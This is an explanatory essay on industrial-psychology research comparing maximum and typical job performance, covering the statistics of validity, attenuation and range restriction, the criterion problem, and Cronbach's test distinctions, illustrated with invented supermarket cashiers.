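# Maximum and typical job performance: what the studies of workers found, and what they imply for testing AI systems

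## The two kinds of performance and the statistics needed to compare them

A supermarket can measure a cashier's speed in two ways. A supervisor can time her as she rings up a cart of test groceries as fast as she can. Or the register can log her speed over a month of ordinary shifts. Industrial psychologists call her speed on the test cart *maximum performance* and her average over the month *typical performance*. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared the two measures in 1988 and found only a weak relation. A later meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (2012), reported a correlation of .42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

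In this research, performance counts as maximum when people know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Typical performance is the average over a long period in which people think little about evaluation and nobody has told them to try their hardest. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) points out that these are the ends of a continuum, so either label is relative. Researchers have interpreted "short" broadly. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) lists maximum-performance measures that lasted from a few minutes to a couple of days, and its own measure lasted five days.

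Employers care about the difference because they can rarely watch an applicant work for a month before hiring. They rely instead on a *predictor*, which is a test, interview or other measure used to forecast how the person will do. The *criterion* is the measure of job performance they hope to forecast. The correlation between predictor and criterion across a group of people is the *validity coefficient*, and it tends to be low. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, pooled 153 samples with 40,740 people and found an average uncorrected correlation of .16 between general mental ability (what different cognitive tests measure in common) and job performance.

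Klehe and Latham credit the psychologists Robert Guion and John Campbell with one explanation for such numbers, which is that many predictors measure people at full effort, while the criterion measures how they work in an ordinary week. If that is right, part of the weakness comes from this mismatch, and a better test of the same kind would not fix that part. The cashier research examined the mismatch directly, using two measures of performance in the same job, both of them criteria.

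### Ability, motivation and Campbell's three choices

Most of this literature takes its account of performance from Campbell. *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance* (Campbell and Wiernik, 2015) defines performance as the things people do that contribute to an organization's goals, as distinct from the results. Scanning groceries is performance, for example, but the store's revenue is an outcome because it also depends on prices and location.

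In Campbell's scheme of 1990, ability has two parts. Declarative knowledge is knowing the facts, such as the code for loose tomatoes. Procedural knowledge and skill is being able to act on them, such as keying in that code without looking. Motivation is the combined effect of three choices:

- whether to make an effort at the task at all (*direction*);
- how much effort to make (*level*);
- how long to keep it up (*persistence*).

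Each condition of maximum performance affects one of these choices. A cashier with a supervisor watching her has little choice but to work on the cart in front of her, which settles the direction of her effort. Accepting the instruction to go as fast as possible settles its level. A few minutes' work requires little persistence. On an ordinary shift, she makes all three choices herself. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli therefore argued that differences between people under test reflect mainly ability, while differences on ordinary days reflect both ability and motivation.

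Textbooks often write performance as ability × motivation. Taken literally, the formula means that a brilliant cashier who makes no effort achieves nothing, and that ability matters more the harder people try. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, tested it on 40 samples with 8,507 people. Adding the product to a forecast based on ability plus motivation raised the correlation between forecast and actual performance from .56 to .58. Ability and motivation as separate terms accounted for about 91% of the differences in performance that the full model explained, and the product accounted for about 9%.

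The product's share was 17% in studies of performance on the job and 2% in laboratory studies. Its direction was also inconsistent. In 23 of 67 analyses, ability counted noticeably more among highly motivated people, and in 17 it counted noticeably less. "Product" is therefore best read loosely, to mean that performance depends on both ability and motivation, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. These results don't undermine the argument about maximum performance, which assumes only that people differ less in motivation under test than on ordinary days.

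### What a correlation measures

A correlation measures how far two sets of scores put people in the same order. (The usual coefficient also takes account of the distances between scores, but with evenly spaced scores like those below it comes to the same thing.) Average speed does not enter into it. Here are four invented cashiers, with their speeds in items per minute:

| Cashier | Ordinary shifts | Under test, ranking unchanged | Under test, ranking changed |
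|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 24 | 22 |
| Ben | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Chloe | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Dev | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Average | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Correlation with ordinary shifts | | 1.00 | .40 |

Everyone speeds up under test in both versions, by four items a minute on average, and the two test columns contain the same four speeds. In the version where the ranking holds, the test correctly shows who is fastest on an ordinary day. In the version where it changes, Chloe comes first under test but third in daily work, so a manager who promoted on the test result would pick her over Ana. Campbell and Wiernik point out that anything that alters performance can raise the group's average, affect people differently, or do both. So neither the change in the average nor the correlation between test and daily performance can be inferred from the other.

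If maximum and typical performance differ only in motivation, tests of ability should predict maximum performance better than typical performance. A toy model gives a rough idea of how much better. In the model, performance is ability plus motivation, and the two are unrelated across people, which is close to what Van Iddekinge and colleagues found (a corrected correlation of .07). Ability and motivation each have a variance of 1, where variance is the standard measure of how widely scores spread. Typical performance then has a variance of 2, and its correlation with ability is 1/√2, or .71. If test conditions cut the variance of motivation to a quarter, the correlation between ability and maximum performance is 1/√1.25, or .89.

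If the test removed all differences in motivation, maximum performance would be the same as ability, and it would correlate .71 with typical performance. The correlation could be much lower only if people differed more in motivation than in ability, or if something besides motivation, possibly measurement error, also lowered it.

### Random error and the correction for attenuation

One timed cart is a small sample of a cashier's work. A torn barcode or a lucky run of tins can move her several places in the ranking. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in a measure that is not random error of this kind. Error spreads the scores out without adding any agreement between the two measures, so it pulls the correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman published the remedy, the *correction for attenuation*, in 1904:

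corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a store finds a correlation of .30 between one timed cart and a month of register data. The reliability is .40 for the cart and .90 for the month, which averages over thousands of items. Dividing .30 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (√(.40 × .90) = .60) gives .50, the correlation two error-free measures would have had. Noise therefore explains a fair part of the apparent gap between test and daily work, but not all of it. Even at a correlation of .50, many workers would rank differently on the two measures.

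Researchers who estimate the validity of a hiring test usually correct only for measurement error in the criterion, because the employer has to use the test with whatever error it contains. A comparison of typical and maximum performance is about the two kinds of performance themselves, so the correction formula should include the reliability of both measures.

The correction overshoots when the reliability estimates used in it are too low. If the cart's true reliability had been .625 instead of .40, the right answer would have been .40, and the store would have overstated it by a quarter. An analyst can easily underestimate reliability by testing cashiers twice, six months apart, because this method treats the real progress that some of them made in between as error.

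*A Confirmatory Test of a Model of Performance Determinants* (McCloy, Campbell and Cudeck, 1994) divides the variance of any performance measure into true differences, random error and contamination, which means differences that are consistent but irrelevant. For example, a cashier who always works the express lane will have an unusual register speed month after month. That consistency looks like reliability, and the formula can't remove it because it corrects only for random error.

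### Range restriction

A correlation also shrinks when researchers have data only on people with a narrow range of scores, a problem called *range restriction*. Suppose a store tests 100 applicants and hires the 50 who score highest. Across all 100, the test would correlate .50 with later speed at the checkout. But the store can measure speed only for the 50 it hired. Their scores are close together, and the data leave out the low scorers, who would have tended to work more slowly, so the correlation the store finds will be below .50.

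Its size depends on the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. According to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, hiring the top half on a test cuts the standard deviation of the scores from 1.0 to .60. With s for that reduced value and r for the correlation in the whole pool, the correlation among those hired is

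restricted r = (r × s) / √(1 + (s² − 1) × r²)

which here gives .30/.92, or .33. Running the formula backwards recovers the .50. The quantity that drives the correction is the ratio of the two standard deviations, 1.0/.60, or 1.67.

Most studies do not contain that ratio. In predictive studies, researchers test applicants, wait, and compare the scores with later performance. In concurrent studies, which are far more common, they test people who already work for the firm. Only predictive studies show the spread of scores in the applicant pool. Meta-analyses took the average ratio from the few predictive studies available and applied it to both kinds of study, which Sackett and colleagues think was a mistake. Paul Sackett, the first author, also led the cashier study, and he and his co-authors admit that they used and taught the faulty methods themselves.

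But in a concurrent study, the firm hired its staff on something other than the test, perhaps an interview. That narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview and test scores correlate. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were around .50. At that level, hiring the top half by interview reduces the standard deviation of the test scores from 1 to .92, a ratio of 1.09. If the invented store had hired by interview and tested its staff afterwards, the true correlation behind its .33 would be closer to .35 than to .50.

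In one European meta-analysis of cognitive tests, the average observed validity across 120 studies was .29. Ratios were available for 20 of the studies, with a mean of 1.61. Corrections for range restriction and for error in the criterion together raised the validity estimate to .62. About 78% of the 120 studies had tested current employees.

Other analysts inferred the ratio from hiring rates, assuming the firm had selected on the test alone. This assumption can produce large errors. A sample of 174 American colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a ratio of 1.54 for SAT scores, but the actual ratio was 1.2. After reworking the evidence, Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of most selection methods by .10 to .20. When the spread in the applicant pool of a concurrent study is unknown, they recommend not correcting for range restriction, because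 they consider a small underestimate less harmful than a large overestimate.

Their arithmetic is hard to fault, but it is unclear whether real workforces match its assumptions. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023), object that Sackett's group used no real-world data on how much restriction concurrent studies contain. They also hold that cognitive tests show similar observed validities in concurrent and predictive studies, which would suggest similar restriction. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking "flawed and misleading", since a gap between two methods' uncorrected validities may reflect only different amounts of restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*,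 and the two sides still disagree.

When researchers compare typical with maximum performance, the range is restricted in another way. Everyone in the sample already holds the job and the slowest have probably left, so typical and maximum speeds both vary less than they would among all applicants. Whether to correct for this depends on which group the researcher wants to learn about. A manager who wants to know whether a timed cart ranks her present staff in the same order as their ordinary shifts do should not correct for it, because her question isn't about applicants.

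## The difficulty of measuring what people do at work, from the 1940s

Corrections for random error and range restriction help only if the criterion, the measure of job performance that a test should predict, measures the right thing. Psychologists who test workers have long doubted that it does. They had many tests but no agreed criterion, and they called this the *criterion problem*. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) begins its history of the issue in 1917 and notes that nearly every pioneer of the field addressed it.

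In the same year the US Army began testing recruits in groups, and some 1.75 million men took its intelligence tests before the end of the First World War. Employers copied the method, but according to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991), employment tests in the 1920s failed fairly consistently to predict which employees would do better.

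The aviation tests of the Second World War seemed to do much better. Between 1926 and 1935, about 61% of the Army's air cadets had failed flight training, so the Army Air Force hired psychologists to build a set of selection tests. To check the tests, the Army sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest.

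Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins then studied whether such tests also predicted how well men flew in combat. They asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to each name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not. None of the tests built to predict success in training predicted these nominations "to any marked degree". The Army's combat studies, which used measures including bombing photographs and ratings, came to the same conclusion.

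That finding is weaker than it looks. Men in combat had already got through selection and training, which restricts the range of their test scores. The nominations were also noisy, since 60% of the men named were named only once. But the Navy study showed that a test's success in predicting training grades can't be taken as evidence that it predicts performance on the job. Jenkins complained in 1946 that between 1920 and 1940 psychologists had published hundreds of articles on building predictors and almost nothing on the criteria those predictors were supposed to predict.

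### Thorndike's three criteria

Thorndike (1949), in *Personnel Selection*, sorted criteria by how close they are to what the employer ultimately wants. The *ultimate criterion* is everything that makes a person good at the job. For a cashier, this would include speed, accuracy, courtesy, honesty and punctuality over all her years at the store. Nobody can observe that in full. An *intermediate criterion* is a partial measure available along the way, such as her register speed in the first year or her supervisor's rating. An *immediate criterion* is available almost at once, such as her score at the end of training. The wartime tests predicted an immediate criterion, graduation from flight school, and Jenkins was trying to obtain an intermediate one.

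Bechtoldt (1951) pointed out that when selection happens in stages, the criterion at one stage can serve as a predictor for the next. A store could check whether training scores predict first-year speed, and whether first-year speed predicts some later measure. But it can't check whether the last measure predicts the ultimate criterion, because it has no measure of that. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, thought Wherry's 1957 remark still fitted the field: "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully". The central difficulty, she argued, is that researchers can validate a predictor against a criterion but generally have no standard against which to validate the criterion itself. They have to argue from the organization's goals that it is relevant.

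### Deficiency and contamination at the checkout

A cashier's items per minute is a contaminated criterion, because working in the express lane makes an irrelevant difference to it. It also suffers from *deficiency*, which means that a criterion leaves out something important.

Items per minute is a deficient measure of a cashier's work because it leaves out courtesy and whether she charged the right price. The omission does most harm when the unmeasured quality takes time. A cashier who helps an elderly customer find his card scans fewer items per minute, so a store that chose its hiring test by how well it predicted speed might end up with a brusque staff.

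The contamination depends on how the register measures time. Suppose it divides the items scanned by all the minutes a cashier is signed on, including those when nobody is in line. Ana scans 20 items a minute when she has a customer, and Dev scans 14. Ana works quiet Tuesday mornings and has a customer half the time, so her recorded speed is 10 items a minute. Dev works Saturdays and has a customer nine-tenths of the time, so his is 12.6. Dev is recorded as the faster cashier even though he scans more slowly. Counting only the minutes between the first and last scan in each sale removes this error, but others remain, since one cashier may get carts full of identical tins and another may get loose vegetables that need a code.

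A toy model shows how the two faults combine. In it, a cashier's value to the store is her speed plus her courtesy, which are uncorrelated across cashiers and each have a variance of 1. A perfect measure of speed correlates 1/√2, or .71, with value. If differences in how busy the shifts are add a variance of .5 to the recorded speed, the correlation drops to 1/√(2 × 1.5), or .58. If cashiers keep the same shifts all year, the correction for attenuation fixes neither fault.

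### Output records, ratings and work samples

Employers and researchers have mostly used three kinds of criterion, which have different faults and measure different kinds of performance.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weaknesses | Kind of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output record over weeks or months | Quantity of work, sometimes errors | Leaves out courtesy and help to others; depends on working conditions | Typical, if workers give little thought to the record |
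| Supervisor's rating | Whatever the supervisor notices and remembers | General impressions, generosity, disagreement between supervisors | Mainly typical |
| Work sample | Skill at selected tasks of the job | Leaves out effort and conduct on ordinary days; expensive | Maximum |

Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, already preferred output records, provided that output depended mainly on the worker's own "ability and persistence". They wanted averages over an extended period, which measure typical performance, and comparisons only between people of similar experience doing the same work. But for jobs that demand high proficiency, they thought a standardized trade test was the best gauge of a worker's actual ability, which is close to maximum performance. They considered supervisors' ratings the least dependable criterion.

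Ratings nevertheless became the usual criterion outside the military. As the National Research Council explains, they are cheap and easy to get, and clients find it plausible that a supervisor knows who works well. But supervisors tend to be lenient and to give one person similar marks on separate qualities, an error called *halo*. Psychologists spent decades redesigning the forms. A 1963 design put a description of behavior beside each point on the scale. A 1972 design gave the supervisor a shuffled list of good, average and poor examples and asked only whether the employee was better than, equal to or worse than each; someone else worked out the score. Neither design consistently reduced the errors.

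Research on how raters think suggests that supervisors form a general impression of a person, which affects what they later remember of her work. So although a rating covers months of ordinary shifts, it isn't an average of them, unlike a register record. It may also reflect some maximum performance, because a cashier can tell when her supervisor is nearby and may work harder then.

The purpose of the scores also matters. Gottfredson cites a 1983 finding by Bartlett that when an organization collected scores on the same performance measure twice, once for research and once for appraisal, the two sets sometimes did not correlate at all. Workers and the supervisors who rate them both have reason to behave differently when they expect the scores to have consequences.

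Work samples avoid much of this by having everyone do the same tasks under the same conditions. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) describes their purpose as finding out what people can do rather than what they know. In a study by Campion (1972), maintenance mechanics at a food company repaired a gearbox, aligned a motor and did two other standard jobs. Their scores on these tasks correlated significantly with supervisors' ratings of their tool use, accuracy and mechanical ability, but none of their scores on paper-and-pencil tests did.

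Inskeep (1971), by contrast, found almost no relationship between current sewing machine operators' times on three tasks and their piece-rate earnings. One task was to sew along a marked pattern on a production machine geared to run more slowly. Because shorter times were better, a useful test would have shown a strong negative correlation with earnings, but the three correlations were −.02, −.06 and −.08.

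Smith finds this surprising, because the tasks were nearly identical to parts of the job, and he suspects that earnings were a flawed measure of performance. Operators on awkward garments or unreliable machines may have earned less however well they sewed. Range restriction may also have contributed. But a gap between maximum and typical performance would produce the same pattern, because the operators who are quickest for a few minutes may not be the ones who keep up their pace all week. Inskeep's figures don't show which of these explanations apply.

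Correlations are much higher when the criterion is a second work sample. Smith reports a review by Robertson and Kandola (1982) in which tests of situational decision making had a median validity of .28 over 53 results. Where the criterion was performance in an assessment center, itself a set of job simulations, the median was .75, though from only seven results. Robertson and Kandola warned that such figures may be closer to reliabilities than to validities. Both measures are taken while people are being tested, so a high correlation between them does not show how either one relates to ordinary work.

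### Do supervisors agree with the records, and with each other?

Ratings and output records don't measure the same thing, and they can rank the same workers differently. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer, Johnson and colleagues, 1995) pooled studies that had collected both. The correlation between them was .39 after correcting for measurement error, so they shared only about 15% of their variance. This doesn't show which measure is less accurate. A supervisor who gives credit for courtesy will rate cashiers differently from how the register data rank them, and she may be the better judge of their value to the store.

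Supervisors also disagree with one another. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, found an average correlation of .52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers' overall performance. Ratings by a single supervisor were more consistent with one another. Researchers have since widely used .52 as the reliability of ratings when correcting validity estimates, which raises those estimates considerably. For example, an observed validity of .30 becomes .42 when divided by the square root of .52.

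Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater Correlations Do Not Estimate the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, objected that differences between supervisors are largely systematic, while the correction is meant for random error. Suppose one supervisor works the Saturday rush and mostly sees how fast Ana is, and another handles complaints and mostly sees how she treats people. Their ratings can differ because they watch different parts of her work, even if neither rating contains much random error. In that case .52 is too low as an estimate of reliability, and a correction based on it makes the hiring test look better than it is. The estimate can also be too high, for example if both supervisors give Ana similar ratings because they have heard the same unfair story about her.

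The original team replied in *Reliability Is Not Validity and Validity Is Not Reliability* (Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000). They argued that Murphy and DeShon had confused whether ratings are consistent with whether they measure the right thing. They also argued that classical measurement theory can count more than momentary random variation as error, including differences between raters. Murphy and DeShon's reasoning, they added, would rule out every measurement model in psychology if applied consistently. Murphy and DeShon defended their approach again in *Progress in Psychometrics* and recommended generalizability theory, which estimates separately how much of the variance in ratings comes from workers, raters, occasions and other sources.

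Much of the dispute depends on what the employer wants to know. Differences between supervisors count as error if she wants a score that any competent supervisor would give, but not if she wants to know what one particular supervisor reliably sees. In the first case, the correlation between supervisors' ratings is a sensible estimate of reliability. Murphy and DeShon seem to be right that a single figure can't serve both purposes. The reply is right that an analyst may count systematic differences between supervisors as error, so long as she says so.

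*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) revised the estimate of agreement between supervisors to .65, using 132 samples and a method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the average. Correcting for that level of agreement raises the observed validity of .30 only to .37. Agreement was .57 for managers and .68 for other workers, and Zhou and colleagues advise against using any overall average in corrections. The researchers who studied cashiers could compare the ratings with register data, but anyone who relies on ratings alone to measure typical performance has to decide how much of their weak relation to a test comes only from disagreement between supervisors.

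### Helping, harm and the case for defining performance as behavior

Supervisors had always considered more than output, and from the 1990s researchers began to include these other aspects of work in their definition of job performance. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, describe a division that Borman and Motowidlo proposed in 1997. *Task performance* is work that produces the organization's goods and services, or directly supports their production. *Contextual performance* is conduct that makes the workplace function, such as helping colleagues, volunteering for extra duties and following the rules when they are inconvenient. Researchers also added *counterproductive work behavior*, which harms the employer or other workers. A cashier's scanning speed, for example, would not show that she lets her friends leave without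 paying.

This widening reduces deficiency, but it also makes the criterion harder to measure with a short test. Helping a new colleague on a slow afternoon is a choice, and a short test may not show who would make it. Almost no cashier would steal with a supervisor watching, so a timed cart gives no information about who steals on other days. For these parts of the job, maximum performance may be a poor guide to typical performance even if maximum and typical scanning speeds agree closely.

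*Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000) reports that the proposed dimensions of job performance correlate positively with one another, and that halo in the ratings does not fully account for this. A measure of one dimension therefore gives some information about the others, so leaving some dimensions out of a measure may be less of a problem than it first appears.

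Campbell's distinction between performance and its results deals with contamination instead. *Job Performance*, a textbook chapter from Texas Wesleyan University, compares this to the difference between playing well and being on the winning side. Two cashiers who do the same things should get the same score, even if one works in a store that is losing customers.

Viswesvaran and Ones do not accept the separation of behavior from results, and count the outcomes that employees bring about as performance too. One reason to include results is that employers pay for them and need them to find out which behaviors are worth having. Another is that measuring behavior directly usually means asking someone to watch and judge it, which has the same problems as ratings. Scanning speed is a favorable case for Campbell, since the number of items scanned follows almost directly from what the cashier does.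 The test cart makes the link even closer, because every cashier scans the same groceries and has no line to wait for.

Electronic records have eased some of these problems. A modern register can log the time of every scan, which removes most random error from a month's average. Analysts can also compare cashiers who worked in the same store at the same hour, which removes much of the contamination from busy and quiet shifts. The records do little for deficiency, because they don't show how kindly a cashier treats customers. Viswesvaran and Ones (2005) point out that even "objective" records depend on people's judgment about what to record. Workers who know about the logging may also change how they work. Later experiments on monitoring examined this effect. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American society of industrial psychologists, says that psychologists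 now understand criteria better than ever, but that a larger and more global workforce has further complicated the criterion problem. It adds that a predictor can improve results in one part of an organization and make them worse in another.

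## Cronbach's tests of maximum and typical performance, 1949 to the 1990s

Lee Cronbach distinguished maximum from typical performance in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* (1949, revised in 1960). He was classifying tests, and psychologists applied the distinction to work itself only later. A test of maximum performance measures the best a person can do, and the tester encourages her to earn the highest score she can. Examples are tests of intelligence, vocabulary and typing speed. Psychologists use a test of typical performance to find out "not what the person can do but what he does", as Klehe and Latham quote from the 1960 edition. Examples are personality questionnaires and interest inventories, in which people report what activities they like.

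Cronbach used courtesy as an example. Nearly any applicant can be polite to an interviewer for half an hour, so the employer learns only that she is capable of it. He wrote that the employer cares whether she "maintains that courtesy in her daily work", when she is not on her best behavior. In a supermarket, that means the end of a Saturday shift, with a long line and no manager in sight.

The two kinds of test also differ in how directly they measure behavior. Intelligence, as psychologists usually define it, is the upper limit of what someone can do intellectually. Kyllonen and Kell (2018) explain in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* that people need to reach that limit only briefly for a tester to observe it. An ability test is therefore a *sample* of the behavior. A tester can't observe months of habitual behavior in an hour, so psychologists usually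 ask people to describe themselves, and the answers are only a *sign* of how they behave. That sign is imprecise, since people's descriptions of their own personality correlate with other people's descriptions of them at only .29 to .41.

Klehe and Latham examined whether the two kinds of test measure different things among students at a Canadian business school. They measured what the students knew about working in a team and how skilled they were at it, and gave 79 of them two interviews about choices they had made in the past and would make in the future. The ability measures formed one group and the interviews another, and the two groups correlated .44. Klehe and Latham had expected some overlap, because people seldom choose a course of action at which they expect to fail. Part of the separation may have come from format, though, since two interviews resemble each other whatever they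 measure.

### Why applicants can fake one kind of test

An applicant who doesn't know what "obdurate" means can't fake the right answer on a vocabulary test, however much she wants the job. She could score below her ability on purpose, but she has no reason to. On a personality questionnaire, she has both the means and the motive to distort her score. If it asks how far she agrees with the statement "I work hard", she can see which answer the employer would like and give it even if it isn't true.

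Kyllonen and Kell cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers told people to make a good impression on a test of the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality research uses. Compared with people given no such instruction, their scores were higher by .48 standard deviations for agreeableness and up to .65 for openness. When researchers asked for a bad impression, scores fell two to three times as far. These experiments show how much people can change their scores when asked. The evidence on how many real applicants distort their answers is mixed.

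The employer could still rank applicants correctly if they all inflated their scores by the same amount, but people of high cognitive ability are better at faking than people of low ability, by roughly half a standard deviation. If two applicants were both of average diligence, an advantage of that size would put the cleverer one at about the 69th percentile and leave the other at the 50th. The questionnaire would then partly measure applicants' ability to work out what the employer wants. In this way, hiring can turn a test of typical performance into a test of maximum performance, though of a different quality from the one the questionnaire was meant to measure.

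### Intelligence on an ordinary day

Cronbach treated intelligence as a matter of maximum performance. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman came to think that it has a typical level too. He and Lloyd Humphreys discussed the distinction in connection with hiring in 1990, and his chapter on maximal and typical performance opens Detterman's *Current Topics in Human Intelligence* (1994). In an example from Kyllonen and Kell, someone with a doctorate in engineering can solve hard mathematical problems but may not bother when nothing depends on it. How much she learns over twenty years will depend partly on how often she makes the effort, which an hour of testing at full effort doesn't measure directly.

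*The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* (Ackerman, 2018) traces the reasoning to Raymond Cattell, who divided intelligence into fluid and crystallized ability. People use fluid ability on unfamiliar problems, such as completing an abstract pattern. Crystallized ability is the knowledge and verbal skill they have built up. In Cattell's account, people invest effort in learning, and personality helps determine where they invest it. If he was right, a measure of how much people like to use their minds should correlate more with crystallized than with fluid ability.

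Maynard Goff and Ackerman built such a measure in 1992 and called the trait *typical intellectual engagement*. People rate how well statements describe them, including statements about solving problems ("I really enjoy tasks that involve coming up with new solutions to problems"), abstract thought ("thinking is not my idea of fun", scored in reverse), and reading ("I read a great deal"). The scale correlated .33 with crystallized ability and .11 with fluid ability, as the theory predicted. Ackerman reports that later correlations with crystallized ability often exceeded .40.

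Those figures could mean that curious people read more and so end up knowing more, or that people who already know a lot find reading more rewarding. Goff and Ackerman allowed for both explanations, and for the possibility that the questionnaire and the ability tests partly measure the same thing. In a 2006 study by Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, Adrian Furnham and Ackerman, engagement correlated .36 with general knowledge, but the relation was no longer statistically significant once they took differences in intelligence into account.

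Crystallized ability complicates Cronbach's division because people's best performance can depend on what they typically did in the past. A vocabulary test is a test of maximum performance, since people are told to do their best. But Ackerman treats the score as an indicator of typical behavior, because people acquire most of their vocabulary through years of ordinary reading. A quiz on produce codes would work similarly, since a cashier who knows the code for kohlrabi has probably spent slow afternoons looking up codes when she could have asked a colleague.

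Despite its name, the engagement scale does not measure typical intelligence, because people fill it in without solving any problems, and someone can enjoy thinking but be bad at it. A direct measure would have to capture how well people reason when they are not trying to impress anyone. Ackerman suggests examining how fluent they are in casual conversation, e-mails and texts, or how they solve problems outside the testing room. School grades partly measure this, since they combine a term's assignments with examinations.

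### Engagement and academic results

The scale's best-known success is its correlation with grades. Sophie von Stumm, Benedikt Hell and Chamorro-Premuzic pooled the evidence in *The Hungry Mind* (2011) and reported a correlation of .33 between typical intellectual engagement and academic performance. They called intellectual curiosity the "third pillar" of academic success, alongside intelligence and effort.

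Powell (2017), in *Do Investment Traits Intellectual Curiosity and Confidence Predict Academic Performance?*, disputes the claim. He reran their analysis with a corrected figure of .29 for engagement, and again with .22, the figure for a closely related scale. More broadly, he argues that a third pillar should improve a forecast that already uses ability and conscientiousness. In an earlier study with Ted Nettelbeck, only one of four curiosity measures did so, and to a limited extent. A further study, of advanced university students, found no improvement. Von Stumm and her colleagues criticized the earlier study, and Powell and Nettelbeck conceded several of the criticisms but kept their conclusion. Powell concludes from the whole literature that curiosity clearly predicts grades, but that the evidence that it adds to the other predictors is mixed. That seems fair, and it suggests that "third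 pillar" overstates the evidence.

A second dispute was over whether the trait was new. In 1994 Thomas Rocklin argued that the scale largely duplicated openness to experience, the Big Five trait that includes curiosity about ideas. Ackerman and Goff replied that the two overlap but are distinct in both theory and data. Their scale relates mainly to the part of openness that concerns ideas. The 2011 meta-analysis gave them some support, because engagement still predicted academic performance after the researchers controlled for openness, but openness did not once they controlled for engagement.

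The reply works less well against *need for cognition*, an older scale that measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Woo, Harms and Kuncel (2007), in *Integrating Personality and Intelligence*, found that the two scales correlated about as highly as their reliabilities permit. The correlation was .78, and if each scale had a reliability of .80, random error would keep even two measures of the same trait from correlating above .80. The scales also related to other variables in much the same way. Powell compared the contents of several curiosity scales and found that, despite some overlap, each covered a different mixture of topics, so they may not be perfect substitutes. But the evidence for two separate traits is weak. The distinction hardly matters for Cronbach's question, because all these scales measure how much people like thinking rather than how well they think on an ordinary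 day.

### Personality at its maximum

Psychologists can also apply Cronbach's idea of maximum performance to personality, by asking about the most extreme behavior a person is capable of. Suppose Ana is chatty with customers most days and Ben is moderately chatty. Ana is the more extraverted on a questionnaire about typical behavior. But when Ben hosts the store's anniversary party, he might be more outgoing than Ana could ever be. Kyllonen and Kell make the general point that a person with a lower average can have a higher upper limit.

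John Wallace proposed treating personality as a set of abilities in 1966. In 1976 Lee Willerman, Robert Turner and Peterson compared typical and maximal measures as predictors, and in 1987 Delroy Paulhus and Martin studied what they called personality capabilities. This approach replaces the question "How assertive are you?" with "How assertive can you be?" Ackerman describes two methods. Researchers can ask people whether they could, for instance, be the life of the party or read alone for a long stretch, or they can instruct people to behave that way and watch whether they succeed. He expects the first method to suit extraversion better than traits such as neuroticism or agreeableness.

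Few researchers have followed this up, and most still treat a trait as a person's average. More research would be useful because a job interview is roughly a test of maximum courtesy, and we don't know how well that predicts ordinary courtesy. The correlation of .42 from the 2012 meta-analysis doesn't answer this question. As Kyllonen and Kell point out, performance at work mixes cognitive skill with personality, so the figure doesn't measure either one alone.

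Researchers can also observe typical behavior in a test, without a questionnaire. Cronbach gave a chapter of his textbook to performance tests of personality, which went back to the Character Education Inquiry, a study of schoolchildren in the 1920s. Its researchers tested honesty by giving the children an opportunity to cheat and recording who took it. The method depends on the children not realizing that the researchers are measuring honesty, because a child who knew would be on her best behavior. Many of these early tests were too unreliable to be of much use, but they show that Cronbach's distinction between maximum and typical performance is not the same as the distinction between tests and questionnaires. A timed task with right answers can reveal typical behavior if people don't know what the tester is looking for.

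### What is at stake for the person taking the test

The usual assumption that everyone tries on an ability test is reasonable for college admission tests. Kyllonen and Kell call it naive when the score has little or no consequence for the test-taker, as in most laboratory research and many national surveys of schoolchildren. Experiments in which researchers paid or otherwise motivated some test-takers confirm that trying harder raises scores.

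They treat the stakes of a test and its maximum or typical character as two distinctions, each needed to interpret a score. They do not say outright that the two are independent, but their examples cover every combination:

| | Much depends on the score | Little depends on the score |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester asks for the person's best** | College admission test: nearly everyone tries hard, though some are anxious | International survey of pupils' reading: effort varies and flags |
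| **The tester asks how the person usually behaves** | Job applicant's personality questionnaire: a reason to fake | Research questionnaire: little reason to fake, but little reason to answer carefully |

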